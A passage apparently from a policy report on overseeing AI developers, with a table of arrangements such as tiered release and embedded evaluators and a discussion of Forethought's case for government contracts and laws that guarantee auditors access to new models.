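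| Tiered release | Access depends on tested risk | Usually the developer | Leaders, if strong models pass | Competitors use weaker standards |
| Openness about safety | The public gets methods, rules and risk assessments | Developer | Executives who rely on secrecy | Accounts are incomplete, or nobody acts on them |
| Embedded evaluators | Inspectors see internal models and records | Company, by agreement | The company's managers | The company removes evidence or ends the agreement |

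In most of these arrangements, the company under scrutiny can end the access it has granted. Forethought considers contracts between companies and governments a promising remedy, because they are fairly easy to arrange and can give both sides a say. For example, an army could buy AI only from companies that let the legislature's auditors test every new model. A company that excluded the auditors would then lose the sale. But a head of state who wanted less scrutiny could agree with the company to drop this requirement, so it would be safer in a law that only the legislature can change.
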